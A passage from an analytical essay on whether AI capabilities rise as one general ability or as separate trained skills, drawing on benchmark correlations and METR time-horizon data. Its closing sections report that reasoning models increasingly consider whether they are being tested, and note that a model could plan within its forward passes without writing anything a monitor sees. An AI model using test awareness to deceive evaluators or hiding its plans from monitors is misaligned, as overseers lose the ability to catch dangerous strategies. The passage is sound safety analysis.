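Many separate heuristics could also produce gains on many tasks at once, because developers train models on many things together. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

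Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce similar scores. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern in the scores. This pattern distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which did well at agentic tasks but were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

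Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 configurations of recent models with scores on the same twelve benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. But release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, as expected if each new generation received better training in everything. Several factors also predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one factor did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. The fact that one number summarises these models well is therefore poor evidence that they contain a single mechanism.

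If the contingent explanation is right, the order in which models gain dangerous abilities would depend on what developers train them to do. Models could still gain these abilities within a short period, since persuasion, programming and computer security all have commercial uses. A narrow ability can also do harm by itself. The program that beat KataGo was bad at Go and needed only one kind of attack.

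Abilities that improve at similar rates can still reach the same level at different times. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with 50% probability. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap corresponds to a delay of nearly two years. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

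Later data from METR confirmed a smooth trend in software tasks, with time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, reports no sign of a slowdown, and METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. This is evidence against sudden general jumps so far, but an average over many software tasks could hide a jump in one dangerous skill, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

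Some shared improvements may not involve search. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, and asked them only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger ones continued for many more steps without a mistake. Better execution would help a model carry out any long strategy, including one a person wrote for it. The $p$ in the twenty-step example could therefore rise for every strategy even if the model never learned to search.

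### When the shared planning is in writing

Written reasoning is the most likely place to find general-purpose search, and it fits the first two premises best. It can also produce large gains. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many steps in a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100. This shows that a new training method can greatly raise reliability without any hidden general planner, although the task was simple and the gain may not be as large elsewhere.

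An overseer is more likely to notice dangerous plans if the model has to write them down. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about whether they were in a test, or about similar features of their situation, as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on. This happened across diverse environments, even though the training was aimed at other abilities. Such awareness could help a model deceive its evaluators, but researchers could see it in the models' written reasoning.

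The protection depends on the text being readable and on the model needing it. A model could form a short or familiar plan within its forward passes and write nothing about it. Monitoring should work best for long or unfamiliar strategies, because a model most needs written intermediate steps for those.
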